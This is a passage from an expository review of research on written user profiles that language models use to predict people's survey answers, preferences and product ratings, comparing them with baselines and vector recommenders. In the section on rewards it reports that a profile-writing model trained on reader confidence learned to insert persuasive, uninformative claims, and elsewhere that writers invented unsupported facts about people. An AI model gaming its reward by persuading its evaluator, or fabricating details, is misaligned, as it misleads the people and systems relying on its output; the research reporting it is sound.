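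A longer profile can be worse for several reasons. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest that the answering model may handle longer text less well, or that training becomes harder because the writer has far more possible texts to choose among. Extra sentences can also mislead a reader who treats everything in the profile as relevant, which may be why Poole and Jahanbakhsh's full list of 19 values worked less well than a short one. And a writer without enough evidence to fill the space may fill the rest with guesses.

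Without a limit, a model trained to write profiles may keep adding text because each addition might earn a reward. At LinkedIn, the output grew so fast that the researchers stopped training early. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth but didn't stop it. A penalty equal to 0.00001 times the square of the number of tokens above 150 worked. A text 20 tokens over that threshold lost almost nothing, while one 300 tokens over lost 0.9 points.

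A fixed limit still doesn't account for some questions needing more information than others. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal sufficient profile as the smallest one whose results come within a chosen margin of the best available. These profiles are selections from a person's past records, not written summaries. For each new request, a program adds one record at a time and stops when another no longer seems worth adding, so it may use none. To learn which records are informative about the person, the program replaces each with a stranger's record on the same topic and checks whether the results get worse. On six tasks, this method did better than eight alternatives.

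The same idea would work for a written profile. Someone describing Irene could choose a fixed set of questions, write a full page about her, and remove sentences as long as the predictions stay just as good. The final profile might be 60 words long for questions about shift swaps and 300 for questions about medical decisions.

### Invented motives

The prompt that Sorensen and colleagues used invited the profile writers to speculate, and they did. Several of the profiles of people who rated chatbot conversations mention a "possible political bias" or a lack of awareness of subtle toxicity. The people described might well dispute these diagnoses. Because different values can lead to the same ratings, the researchers warn that the writer may choose among them arbitrarily.

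Testing a profile on held-out choices doesn't always expose a wrong guess about the reasons behind them. If Irene refuses nearly every Sunday shift, a writer might conclude that she is religious, when she actually has lunch with her brother. Both explanations predict that she will refuse next Sunday. Their predictions differ only when her brother is away, so if he was never away during the year, the record can't show which is right. The profile would score perfectly on the held-out shifts and then lead an assistant to assume that she objects to abortion or wants a chaplain at her bedside. It would have been safer to write "she refuses nearly every Sunday shift; the record does not show why".

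Writers also fill gaps in a record with details typical of similar people. Arora and colleagues gave their writer a record containing only a person's education and current job at a secondary school. The summary credited the person with leadership, public speaking and skill in Microsoft Office. The researchers consider this useful when the record is thin, and the guesses may well be right about most people in such a job. But a reader who takes them as facts about this person will be too confident, and could probably have guessed the same things from the job title.

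Training on predictions somewhat discourages false statements, since they can mislead the reader. In Wu's study, an automatic judge rated the trained writer's summaries more factual than the untrained writer's in 61 to 78 percent of comparisons. A writer trained instead on a model's grades for qualities such as coherence and accuracy claimed that one person wanted paperbacks, although the record was a list of titles and ratings that didn't mention them. The writer trained on predictions also invented things occasionally.

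### Decisive details and persuasion

The choice of reward affects what the writer keeps. The LinkedIn researchers tried one reward that was 1 when the reader correctly predicted whether someone would apply for a job, and another that grew with the reader's confidence in the right answer. Under the confidence-based reward, the writer concentrated on recent activity, which was often decisive. It dropped most of what it knew from other sources, because a fact that raised the reader's confidence only a little added little to the reward.

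Such a writer would focus on Irene's refusal to work Sundays, because it explains so many of her answers to shift offers. The writer might leave out that she once worked a night shift for a colleague whose child was in hospital. Including that fact would barely affect the average prediction, even though it reveals more about her than twenty refusals to work on a Sunday.

The confidence-based reward also led the writer to try to persuade the reader. One summary said the relevance score for certain jobs was "extremely high", which gives no information about the job seeker and would raise the reader's confidence whether or not the person was interested. A model judging the summaries rated 84.7 percent of their content accurate, compared with 89.5 percent under the simpler reward, and marked them much lower for conciseness.

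### Profiles tuned to one reader

A model trained to write summaries for a single reader model may learn wording that works only for that reader. At LinkedIn, summaries from a model trained on yes-or-no predictions about single jobs improved the company's click predictor more than summaries from a model trained on ranking several jobs. The researchers think this is because the click predictor was also trained on single yes-or-no cases.

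However, much of the benefit carries over to other readers. Wu and colleagues gave their film summaries to a model that had not been part of the training, and its accuracy rose from 58 to 67 percent, nearly as large a gain as the original reader's. Summaries from Nam and colleagues' writer improved GPT-4o's predictions of people's preferences by 19.5 percent, but improved the newer GPT-4.1's predictions by only 2.9 percent.

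People are a harder test than language models because they are unlikely to interpret a profile the way a model does. Tennenholtz and colleagues had 24 people predict strangers' preferences from profiles written before and after training. The profiles written after training led to better predictions in 53 to 66 percent of comparisons, against 56 to 77 percent when a language model did the same task. Part of the difference could be because predicting a stranger's taste from a paragraph is difficult without practice, as the researchers note, and the rest may come from wording that means more to a model than to a person.

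## Predicting a person's survey answers from a description

The largest tests of how well a model uses a description of a person come from survey research. Researchers give a language model a persona based on a real participant and compare its questionnaire answers with the participant's. Some have concluded that a model can nearly substitute for a particular person. Others, using partly the same data, have concluded that it mostly predicts what people in general would say.

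### Interviews, summaries and self-written paragraphs

The best-known study of this kind is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), since revised and retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, following a script that began with their life story and then covered their families, health, political views and experiences with the police. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each on average. They then took the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey about politics, religion, family and work, completed a personality test, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

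In the 2024 version, GPT-4o read each transcript and answered 177 GSS questions as that person. The table gives normalised accuracy, where 1 means the model matched people's answers as often as they repeated their own.

| What the reader had | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|
| Interview transcript | 0.85 |
| Bullet-point summary of the interview | 0.83 |
| Transcript with 80% of the exchanges removed | 0.79 |
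| Other survey answers and choices in the games | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, race and political leanings | 0.71 |
| Paragraph written by the participant | 0.70 |

(The second, third and fourth rows come from a random 100 participants, for whom the full transcript also scored 0.85.)

To test whether the model was relying on the way people talked, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o strip out the interviews' phrasing and keep their content. The resulting summaries were lists of labelled facts, such as the kind of town the person grew up in, how many siblings they had and how often they had married. These figures show that phrasing mattered little, but not that summarising an interview loses almost nothing or that 200 words would have been enough. They also don't show that people's descriptions of themselves are almost useless.

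The shortened transcripts are a better guide to the effect of length. Removing 60 percent of the exchanges lowered raw accuracy only from 68.0 to 66.4 percent, but removing another 20 percent lowered it by 2.7 more percentage points. People evidently repeat themselves often in two hours, so the first cuts mostly remove things the reader could learn elsewhere in the transcript. But even the shortest version contained about 1,300 of the participant's own words, several times as many words as a typical value profile.

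The instructions for the self-written paragraphs asked people to describe themselves as they might to a stranger, including their background, personality and demographics. They did not ask people what they valued most or what they would give up for it. One participant wrote about being 20, living in New York with parents and a younger sister, and liking sport, travel and new restaurants, and also mentioned valuing family a lot. People wrote these paragraphs after the long interview, the surveys and the games, when many were probably tired.

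The demographic descriptions had an advantage over the paragraphs because they included the person's ideology and political party, which help predict answers to a survey with many political questions. A score of 0.70 is therefore a fair measure of how well a casual introduction predicts answers. Someone who set out to describe their values might do much better, particularly if they knew the survey's topics.

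The model also had notes that resemble a value profile. Before the test, GPT-4o had read each interview in the role of a psychologist, an economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and written up to 20 observations in each role. As the psychologist, it inferred that one man valued his independence, because he liked travelling for work and complained that his mother was overprotective. For each survey question, the model received the notes from the most relevant role along with the transcript, so the main result doesn't show how useful the notes would be alone.

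### How much better than a guess

Normalised accuracy gives the model credit for answers it could have got right by chance. In the 2024 version, random guessing would have got about 27 percent of the answers right. Counting only correct answers above that level lowers the interview score from 0.85 to about 0.77 and the paragraph score from 0.70 to about 0.55.

The revised version includes a more demanding baseline, which is to always choose the most common answer to each question. It uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and only the 150 questions that remained after the researchers dropped near-duplicates. Random guessing would get 35 percent of these right, the most common answer is right 59.3 percent of the time, and people repeated 79.5 percent of their own answers. The last two columns of the table show how much of the gap between each baseline and people's own consistency the model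 closed.

| What the reader had | Right answers | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap above chance | Share of the gap above the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 56% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 57% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 77% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 77% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 85% | 67% |

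Predictions from the paragraph achieved three quarters of what was possible by the usual measure, but almost nothing by the strictest. The strictest measure may slightly understate the paragraph's value, because the model wasn't given the most common answers and may have used real information from the paragraph while guessing wrongly about people in general. The interview and the survey answers provided strong evidence that the model learnt something about individuals. With either one, its accuracy was about halfway between that of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. With both, it was two thirds of the way.

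In the 2024 version, interviews clearly beat survey answers, and adding the survey answers to the interview did not improve the score. In the revision, the two sources are equally good, and combining them gives the best results in every part of the survey. The cause of the difference is unclear because both the model and the questions changed. Anyone collecting material for a profile can no longer assume that a long interview makes a questionnaire unnecessary.

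Results for single questions show that accuracy can be misleading. One GSS question asks whether a police officer may hit a citizen who has said vulgar things to him. The 2024 model predicted 94 percent of people's answers correctly, for a normalised accuracy of 1.0, but the correlation between its predictions and the answers across people was −0.01. Nearly everyone disapproves, and the model did not identify the exceptions. On whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, the model was right only 49 percent of the time, but the correlation was 0.60. The immigration predictions would therefore be much more useful for finding out how a person differs from their colleagues.

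The games were the only part of the study in which participants' choices affected how much money they received. In one game, each person decided how to split five dollars with a stranger. In 2024, predictions from the interviews had a correlation of 0.11 with people's choices in this game, while people's own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of a little under 0.5. In the revision, predictions across all five games were off by an average of 27 percent of the possible range with demographics and 29 percent with interviews and survey answers, compared with 21 percent when people repeated the games. The model overestimated how often people would choose the option that earned them the most money.

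A two-hour interview about someone's life story improved predictions of their views on politics and religion, but not of how generous they would be with a few dollars. Generosity toward a stranger in an unfamiliar game may have little to do with the generosity people talk about in interviews. For example, Irene would give her brother almost anything, but that is weak evidence of how much of five dollars she would give someone she will never meet.

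### Digital twins and the average answer

Some researchers call a model that imites one person a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building and testing such twins. Over three sessions, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions, including 279 about personality and others about reasoning, money and demographics. The questions held out for testing came from classic experiments on judgement and from a task in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price. In a fourth session, participants answered the held-out questions again and reproduced their earlier answers with 81.7 percent accuracy, a score that gives partial credit for near misses.

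Ahn and colleagues rescored the original twins' predictions with nearly the same method. The twins, models given hundreds of each person's answers, were 72.7 percent accurate, or 89 percent as accurate as the people themselves. This is close to the interview-based result in the GSS study. But predicting the item mean for everyone, which uses no information about the individual, was more accurate, at 75.6 percent, or 93 percent as accurate as the people themselves.

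The same thing happened in three other datasets. One came from the test by Peng and colleagues, who had twins of people from the same pool predict their answers in 19 new studies. Another was a survey from the 2016 American election, and the third a collection of 210 social science experiments, some of which the researchers had used to train the model. (The scores follow different rules, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.)

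| Dataset | Model with a persona | Item mean for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| New studies with people from the same pool | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| 2016 election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Social science experiments, tested on 40 held-out studies | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The item mean does well because most people's answers aren't very far from the average. The score of 76.9 in the second row means the average was wrong by about 23 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

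One weakness of this comparison is that the item means came from other people's answers to the same questions, which the model had never seen. No such average exists for a question that nobody has been asked, so a model that estimates it well could still be useful for predicting Irene's answer. Some researchers leave such baselines out of their studies for this reason. But the result shows that a high accuracy score is not evidence that a model has captured anything specific to the person. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that favourably presented the results of using models in place of people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported the item-mean baseline.

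### What a persona adds to the average

To measure what the personas contributed, Ahn and colleagues looked only at how each person's answers differed from the average answer to each question. On 49 Twin-2K-500 questions that people answered twice, about four weeks apart, 61.2 percent of this variation was stable and 38.8 percent was noise. People's general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6.4 percentage points of the stable part. The other 54.8 points were person-by-item signal, meaning differences specific to particular questions.

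The twins recovered about 10 percent of the person-by-item signal and 32 percent of the general tendency. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which are also noisy, recovered 58 and 88 percent, respectively. A persona of this kind would better convey that Irene tends to agree with questionnaire statements, regardless of their content, than that she would turn down better pay to live near her brother.

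Peng and colleagues found that the average correlation across people in their new studies was only about 0.20. They tried several kinds of persona, and comparing these is the closest the studies come to testing the effect of profile length. The table gives Ahn and colleagues' analysis of GPT-4.1's predictions when the model was set to choose its most probable answer each time. The third column includes both the general tendency and the person-by-item signal, but the researchers estimated the third and fourth columns separately, so the fourth can be larger.

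| Persona | Length in tokens | Variation around the item means predicted | Person-by-item part, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 50 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Demographics | about 120 | 2.2% | 3.1 |
| Summary of psychological traits | about 500 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Full persona from earlier surveys | about 2,100 | 4.4% | 4.3 |

The summary, at roughly 375 words, is the closest to a written profile. It was four times as long as the demographic description but did no better on the person-by-item part. It mostly added information about people's general tendency. The full persona did best, but its 4.3 points were only about 9 percent of the researchers' estimate of the person-by-item signal.

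Differences this small depend on the settings. When the model chose its answers with some randomness, the summary predicted 3.7 percent of the variation and the full persona only 3.1 percent. It is safer to conclude that none of the descriptions helped the model much than that a summary is better or worse than the record it summarizes. Still, the model's limited success was specific to each person. When the researchers swapped its predictions among participants, the variation predicted fell from 4.4 percent to at most 0.04 percent.

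The results also varied greatly by question topic. Twin-2K-500 asked people how strongly they supported each of ten policies, and what share of the public they thought supported it. Most of the other 29 questions came from experiments on judgement, such as rating the risk of bicycles, or the quality of a decision after learning its outcome. The figures in the next table are percentages of the variation around the item means within each set of questions.

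| Questions | Person-by-item signal available | Recovered by the twins | Recovered by people's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimates of public support for them | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Other questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The twins recovered about a quarter of the available signal on people's own policy views and less than 1 percent on the other questions. Different scales may explain some of the difference between the first two rows, but they can hardly explain why the model recovered almost no signal in the third. The personas included people's party, ideology and religion, which are plainly relevant to their policy views, but it is less clear how a personality test would help predict someone's opinion of bicycles.

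The overall figure of 10 percent therefore depends on the mix of questions. A test with only policy questions would have produced a much better result, and one without them would have suggested that personas are worthless. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with values. A value profile isn't meant to predict opinions about bicycles, so a failure there is no reason to distrust the profile on questions about family or money.

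Even within politics, some answers are much easier to predict than others. In the election survey, an older model, GPT-3, predicted 21 percent of the variation around the average answer for people's ideology and 19 percent for their party identification. It predicted 0.05 percent for how patriotic they felt, which is closer to a value than ideology or party identification.

### Why the studies disagree

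Part of the disagreement is about which score to use. Toubia and colleagues measured their twins' accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, and the twins did well. Peng and colleagues measured correlation across people for nearly the same twins, and the twins did badly. Both results are correct, because a twin can get high accuracy mostly by predicting the typical answer to each question, while a high correlation requires predicting how people's answers differ.

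The choice of score doesn't fully explain why the results differ. In the GSS study, the interviews helped the model tell people apart, and it did better than guessing the most common answer by 10 percentage points. In the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the models did worse than guessing the average. Both baselines were strong for the score used, since the most common answer is the best single guess when only exact matches count, and the mean does well when near misses earn credit.

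One likely reason is that the interviews covered many of the same topics as the survey. The interviewer asked people how they would describe their political views, whether they voted and what they thought about race and policing, and a large part of the GSS is about politics, religion and family. Across people, the 2024 predictions had an average correlation of 0.49 with answers to seven questions about when abortion should be legal, and 0.35 with answers to thirteen questions about confidence in institutions. Opinions on such subjects tend to be related, so knowing one helps predict the others. The new studies in Peng and colleagues' test covered a much wider range of topics, and the personas came from surveys designed for other purposes.

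The difference between the models probably matters less than it might seem. Among the twins in the new studies, GPT-5 predicted 2.2 percent of the variation around the item means and Gemini 3 Pro predicted 2.8 percent, both less than the older GPT-4.1 with the same full persona. A more capable model evidently doesn't always predict people's answers better. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Claude Opus 5.5 is far more capable, so the low figures don't establish a limit on how well answers can be predicted from a profile.

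A model may also rely too much on a description it has interpreted correctly. When Park and colleagues gave a model only demographics, its simulated people gave answers that varied too little and followed their political ideology too closely. Adding the interviews and survey answers reduced the first error by only 57 percent and the second by 60 percent. Irene distrusts anyone who claims to know what is good for other people. A model might infer a whole political outlook from this and predict that she opposes speed limits, school meals and the licensing of plumbers, although she has never objected to any of them.

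This exaggerated consistency distorts the totals in a population survey. It also produces mistakes in predicting one person's answers, and these are hard to notice because each prediction seems to follow from the profile.

### Missing information or a reader that fails to use it

When a twin recovers only a tenth of the signal, either the persona doesn't contain the rest or the model fails to extract it. Ahn and colleagues say that their main comparison can't distinguish these explanations, but they provide a useful clue. They ran a ridge regression on much of the material behind the personas. This statistical method multiplies each fact in a record by a weight and adds up the results. They fitted the weights to other participants' answers, penalising large weights to make the regression less likely to fit coincidences.

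| | Language model | Ridge regression | Stable variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 15.4% | 61.2% |
| New studies with people from the same pool | 4.4% | 9.0% | about 61%, assumed |

In Twin-2K-500, the regression predicted nearly three times as much of the variation as the language model did. At least 10 percentage points of the variation that the language model missed must therefore have been predictable from the records, so predicting them did not require a longer persona.

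The regression had an advantage over the language model because it learnt from many other people's answers to each question. It could discover, for example, that anxious people rate a certain risk higher, whereas the language model had to work this out from general knowledge. Someone who wants to predict Irene's answer to a new question would be in the language model's position. The regression shows that the records contained information, but not that any reader could have used it without that training.

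The regression still left about 46 of the 61 points of stable variation unpredicted. Most of the missing information may not be in the records, but the regression can't prove that, because a better method might have found more. The regression used only demographics and numerical answers, so it ignored anything people had written in their own words, and a weighted sum can't represent a fact that matters only in combination with another. People's earlier answers show that much of the remaining signal is stable, but they don't show that personality scores contain any of it.

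The GSS study allows a more direct comparison, because the researchers varied the model's training and the information it received about each person separately. They used Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download and train. Given the interviews and survey answers, the model was right 69.0 percent of the time without training and 75.2 percent after training on other participants' answers to the same questions. The information about each person was the same, so the 6.2-point gain came from training. A model trained the same way but given only demographics was right 62.2 percent of the time, 13 points below the trained model with the interviews and survey answers and also below the untrained one.

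Ahn and colleagues found that training made readers worse, which appears to contradict this. The results differ because of what the models trained on. In the GSS study, the model trained on the same questions it would later answer, but with different people. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 trained on participants' earlier survey answers and then answered new questions. Its predictions became nearly as varied as people's real answers, but it did not learn which person would give which answer, and the person-by-item part fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

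The collection of social science experiments shows the same pattern within a single model. After one kind of training, the model predicted 7.6 percent of the variation around the item means in the studies it had trained on, but only 0.7 percent in held-out studies. A small commercial model with no such training predicted 1.5 and 1.8 percent, respectively. Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles preserved about three quarters of the usable information in people's past ratings, but their reader had also trained on the same kind of question. A reader of Irene's profile may do considerably worse than those results suggest on an entirely new question, such as what to do about a feeding tube.

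A tester could separate the two explanations more cleanly by including the person's earlier answer to the same question in the persona, since that answer is certain to be relevant. If the model then recovered about 58 percent of the person-by-item signal, as the earlier answers themselves do, that would show it can use relevant facts and that the original persona must have lacked them. If it still recovered only 10 percent, the problem would be that the model fails to use relevant facts.

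The tester could then replace the earlier answer with less direct information and see where the score drops. Irene's profile might first contain her answer about turning down better pay to stay near a relative, then a sentence saying that she sees her brother every Sunday, and finally only the statement that she puts her family first. If the model succeeded with the first two and failed with the third, the profile would need a more specific sentence. But if a person who knew nothing else about Irene got the question right from the third, it would make more sense to change the model.

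### Whose answers are hardest to predict

The 2024 version of the GSS study also compared accuracy between groups. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the groups the model predicted best and worst.

| Groups compared by | Gap with demographics | Gap with interviews | Group predicted worst from interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 12.4 | 7.9 | Conservatives |
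| Political party | 9.8 | 6.0 | Strong Republicans |
| Education | 5.2 | 5.8 | People who had not finished high school |
| Race | 3.3 | 2.1 | Black participants |
| Sex | 0.6 | 0.5 | Men |

Politics made the largest difference to accuracy. With demographics alone, the model correctly predicted 63 percent of the answers of people who called themselves extremely liberal, but only 51 percent of conservatives' answers. With interviews, the figures rose to 74 and 66 percent, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 8. With self-written paragraphs, the gap between the extremely liberal and the extremely conservative was still 12 points.

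These are differences in raw accuracy, so they don't show that the model captured conservatives' views less well. If conservatives disagree with one another more on these questions, or change their answers more often, they would be harder for anyone to predict. The model may also have learnt more from text written by liberals. Measuring each group's own consistency and most common answers would help separate these explanations. The result for education is less certain than the others because only about 24 participants had not finished high school.

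Interviews didn't narrow every gap, but they let a reader recognise someone whose views differ from their group's. One participant in the study was a Republican who strongly supported the party's views on immigration but also supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. A reader who knew only his party would probably get his answers on abortion and marijuana wrong, and one sentence in his profile would be enough to correct both predictions.

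## Text profiles in recommender systems

Recommender systems record what people choose when nobody is interviewing them, which allows a test of written profiles that surveys can't provide. Most of these systems already describe each person with a list of numbers that works well, so the baseline for a written profile is much stronger than guessing.

### Vectors and the case for readable text

Engineers call a list of numbers such as (2, −1) a vector. Suppose a video service assigns the vector (2, −1) to Irene, (1.5, −1) to an Icelandic detective series and (0.5, 1) to a beach comedy. To score a programme for her, the service multiplies her first number by the programme's first number, does the same with the second numbers and adds the results. The detective series gets 3 + 1 = 4 and the comedy gets 1 − 1 = 0, so the service shows Irene the detective series first.

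An algorithm sets these numbers by starting with random ones and adjusting them, for all viewers and programmes at once, until the scores fit what people have watched or rated. The method is called collaborative filtering because Irene's recommendations depend on the behaviour of everyone who has watched the same things. Real vectors are much longer, and a single number in one may not correspond to anything we could name, such as a liking for snow. If a neighbour's child used Irene's account for a week, she couldn't find the resulting changes in her vector and undo them. She could only watch more detective series and wait for the algorithm to readjust the numbers.

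*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the vector with a written summary short and clear enough for the person to check and edit, and basing all recommendations on it. In the paper's invented example, a system infers from a few ratings that someone likes films about prison and dislikes complicated ones. The person deletes both statements and adds that they like positive science fiction, especially at the end of the week. The researchers didn't claim that text would produce better recommendations. They expected vectors to improve as a person's record grew, and suspected that it would be harder to fit the extra information into a summary of limited length.

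### Predicting star ratings

Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, tried the idea on people with plenty of past reviews. Their method had three steps:

1. A program takes a key word from each review, such as "pool" in a hotel review, and picks the five that say most about the person. A word ranks higher if it comes up often and goes with clearly high or low ratings.
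2. A language model reads five reviews for each word and writes a profile of up to 200 tokens.
3. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that the researchers trained on known ratings, reads the profile and an item's title and predicts how many stars out of five the person gave it.

On Amazon reviews of films and television, the typical error was 0.94 stars with the profile and 0.93 with vectors, by a measure that gives large errors more weight. On hotel reviews, the errors were 0.80 and 0.79.

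In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) repeated the experiment with the original profiles and got nearly the same errors, 0.95 and 0.81. They then gave the reader other texts in place of the profile. The table shows the results for Amazon when the reader also saw the item's title. The ranking score is 1 when the items are in the best possible order.

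| What the reader had | Average error in stars | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 0.788 | 0.928 |
| Up to five of the person's own reviews | 0.776 | 0.928 |
| Up to five reviews of the item by other people | 0.864 | 0.934 |

(The profile's average error was only 0.687 in the main comparison, for what appears to be the same set-up. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is safest to compare the rows only with one another.)

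The profile did almost as well as the person's own reviews, although its writer could draw on up to 25 reviews and the reader in the second row saw at most five. More surprisingly, the third row shows that a reader who knew nothing about the person put the items in a slightly better order than a reader with the profile. The ranking score covers only items the person had chosen and reviewed, about six per person on average, and anyone who puts the generally liked ones first will do well.

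### A shift in every rating

To find out what the profile contributed, Mamie and van den Bergh had the reader predict a rating for every combination of 25 real profiles and 24 items. They split the variation in these predictions into three parts:

| What the reader saw of the item | Item | Profile | Interaction of profile and item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 48.3% | 47.6% | 4.1% |
| Title and description | 35.5% | 48.5% | 16.1% |

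The first two parts resemble the item mean and the personal tendency in a survey answer. Suppose the reader predicts that one person will give two films 4.6 and 4.0 stars, and that another will give them 3.8 and 3.2. Switching between their profiles changes each prediction by 0.8 stars, but both people get the same recommendation. Only the interaction, the counterpart of the person-by-item signal, can put the films in a different order for different people. With titles alone, the reader had mainly learnt from the profile how generously the person rates. This would also explain the third row of the earlier table, since a reader who can't adjust for generous raters makes larger errors but can still put the films in a good order.

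An editing test gave the same result. The researchers wrote a one-sentence profile of someone who likes romantic comedies, a second version that added action scenes and thrillers, and a third about crime and mystery. The reader predicted ratings for 330 items, 110 each of romance, action and crime. Changing the profile from romance to crime raised the predicted ratings of crime items by 0.086 stars and those of romance items by 0.059, and the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. Crime items rose about 4 places out of 330, and their share of the top 50 went from 28 to 30 percent.

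The researchers also changed the numbers inside the model directly to push its representation of the profile away from romance and towards crime. When they applied a simple classifier to this representation, its confidence that the person liked crime rose from 6 percent to practically 100 percent, but the average rank of the crime items changed by at most 0.2 places. The way the researchers chose the push partly guaranteed the classifier's result, but nothing guaranteed that the recommendations would barely change.

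Ramos and colleagues had found the opposite in an editing test. They had a language model add a liking for some feature to 200 real profiles, then counted how many of the reader's top ten items had that feature. The number rose for every feature they tried. Mamie and van den Bergh didn't repeat this exact test, and their one-sentence profiles were much shorter than the ones the reader had trained on, so the conflict remains partly unexplained. Other editing studies, which used different readers, have had more success.

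The most damaging result came from a test closer to what a recommender does. For each of 200 people, Mamie and van den Bergh mixed one item the person had liked with 99 the person had never reviewed. Each method then ranked all 100:

| Method | Trained to | Average percentile of the liked item | Liked item ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Rank items | 81 | 13.0% |
| Most popular items first | No training | 70 | 6.0% |
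| Vectors | Predict ratings | 55 | 2.0% |
| Profile, with titles | Predict ratings | 54 | 1.5% |
| Profile, with titles and descriptions | Predict ratings | 51 | 1.5% |

A random order would put the liked item at the 50th percentile on average. The profile did barely better than a random order and much worse than recommending the same popular items to everyone.

### Text or training

Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective. Every training example was an item the person had chosen and reviewed. People who hate horror seldom buy horror films, so the reader had no examples of films people had avoided. It could reduce its errors by learning who gives high ratings and which items get them, without learning which items suit whom.

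The third row of the table supports this explanation. Vectors trained on ratings did almost as badly as the profile, so the failure can't be peculiar to text. But the researchers didn't train a text reader to rank items, so the experiment can't show how well one would do. GPT-2 is also a very weak reader by current standards, and its representation of a profile contained little trace of the person's favourite genre. A classifier given that representation identified the genre 45 percent of the time, while always guessing romance would have been right 53 percent of the time. Either the writer left the genre out or the reader failed to pick it up.

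The vectors' score of 81 also needs qualification. The liked items had about twice as many reviews as the alternatives, so much of the vectors' lead over the profile came from favouring popular items. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* that an item someone never reviewed isn't necessarily a bad recommendation, because they may never have come across it.

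Tan and colleagues designed a test that avoids both problems. They took groups of two to four people who had bought the same product at about the same time, and asked language models to judge who liked it more, relative to each person's usual ratings. If someone who averages 4.8 stars and someone who averages 3.2 both give a kettle 4 stars, the second person liked it more. A model therefore can't do well just by knowing which products are popular or who rates generously. The best of 19 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means it put 59 percent of pairs in the right order. Adding a written profile to a few relevant past purchases raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.11 to 0.15. These models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better, but the small gain suggests that the profiles contained some information about individual taste.

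Other researchers have trained models to choose items from text profiles instead of predicting ratings. In *TEARS*, Penaloza, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 200-word summaries from up to 50 of a person's film or book ratings. Recommendations from text alone were substantially worse than those from vectors. When the researchers trained the text and vector representations to match and then blended them, the blend could beat vectors alone, so the summaries evidently contained useful information that the vectors lacked.

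In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built profiles from clothing photographs, film trailers and music recordings, withholding titles and artists' names from the profile writer. They report accuracy competitive with standard vector models and better than *TEARS*. But for people with a known history, their system can use a vector in place of the text, so its accuracy is an imperfect measure of what the text alone preserved.

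The loss therefore comes partly from training and probably partly from the limits of text. A writer can only describe similarities that someone can put into words, while a vector can record that people who liked one obscure film also liked another, even if nobody could say what the two have in common.

### People with few recorded choices

Vectors are weakest for new users, because a service that has seen Irene watch only two programmes has little data for setting her numbers. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) compared written descriptions with chosen items for the same people. The 153 participants took a median of 67 seconds to describe the films they liked, in about 45 words, and a median of 174 seconds to name five favourites. They then rated 40 other films, estimating how much they would like any they hadn't seen.

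The table shows how well several methods ranked those films. The first column of scores covers 20 films that the researchers picked at random from lists of more and less popular titles, and the second covers films the person hadn't seen. A perfect ranking would score 1.

| What the method used | Random films | Unseen films |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random order) | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| General popularity | 0.624 | 0.534 |
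| Five favourite films, best conventional method | 0.644 | 0.577 |
| Five favourite films, language model | 0.636 | 0.572 |
| Written description, language model | 0.650 | 0.571 |
| Both, language model | 0.640 | 0.570 |

The description did about as well as the five films and took less than half the time. Combining the two didn't clearly help, and neither did adding what people disliked. But the margins of error were around 0.03, larger than any of the differences between the last four rows. On the random films, general popularity worked almost as well as any personal information. The experiment supports the claim that a 45-word description can substitute for five favourite films, but those films gave the recommender little information.

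Later work mostly agrees. In a January 2026 summary of earlier studies, Zhou and colleagues write that text profiles are usually about as accurate as existing systems and may have a particular advantage for people with little history. Öncel and colleagues designed their system to rely on text alone for new users.

*SciNUP* (Arustashvili and Balog, 2025) tested how well a short text profile alone can predict which papers a researcher will cite. Language models wrote profiles of 1,000 researchers, averaging 117 words, based on the first half of each researcher's papers. Each profile was then used to rank 1,000 candidate papers from the researcher's own fields. The best single method placed 42 percent of the papers the researcher later cited in its top 100, compared with about 10 percent for a random order. Profiles of at most three sentences worked at least as well as ones nearly twice as long.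 Results were worse for researchers with broad interests, perhaps because one paragraph had to cover several unrelated subjects. The study did not compare the profiles with vectors, and a scientist's field is much easier to put into words than a taste in films.

### Whether people recognise themselves

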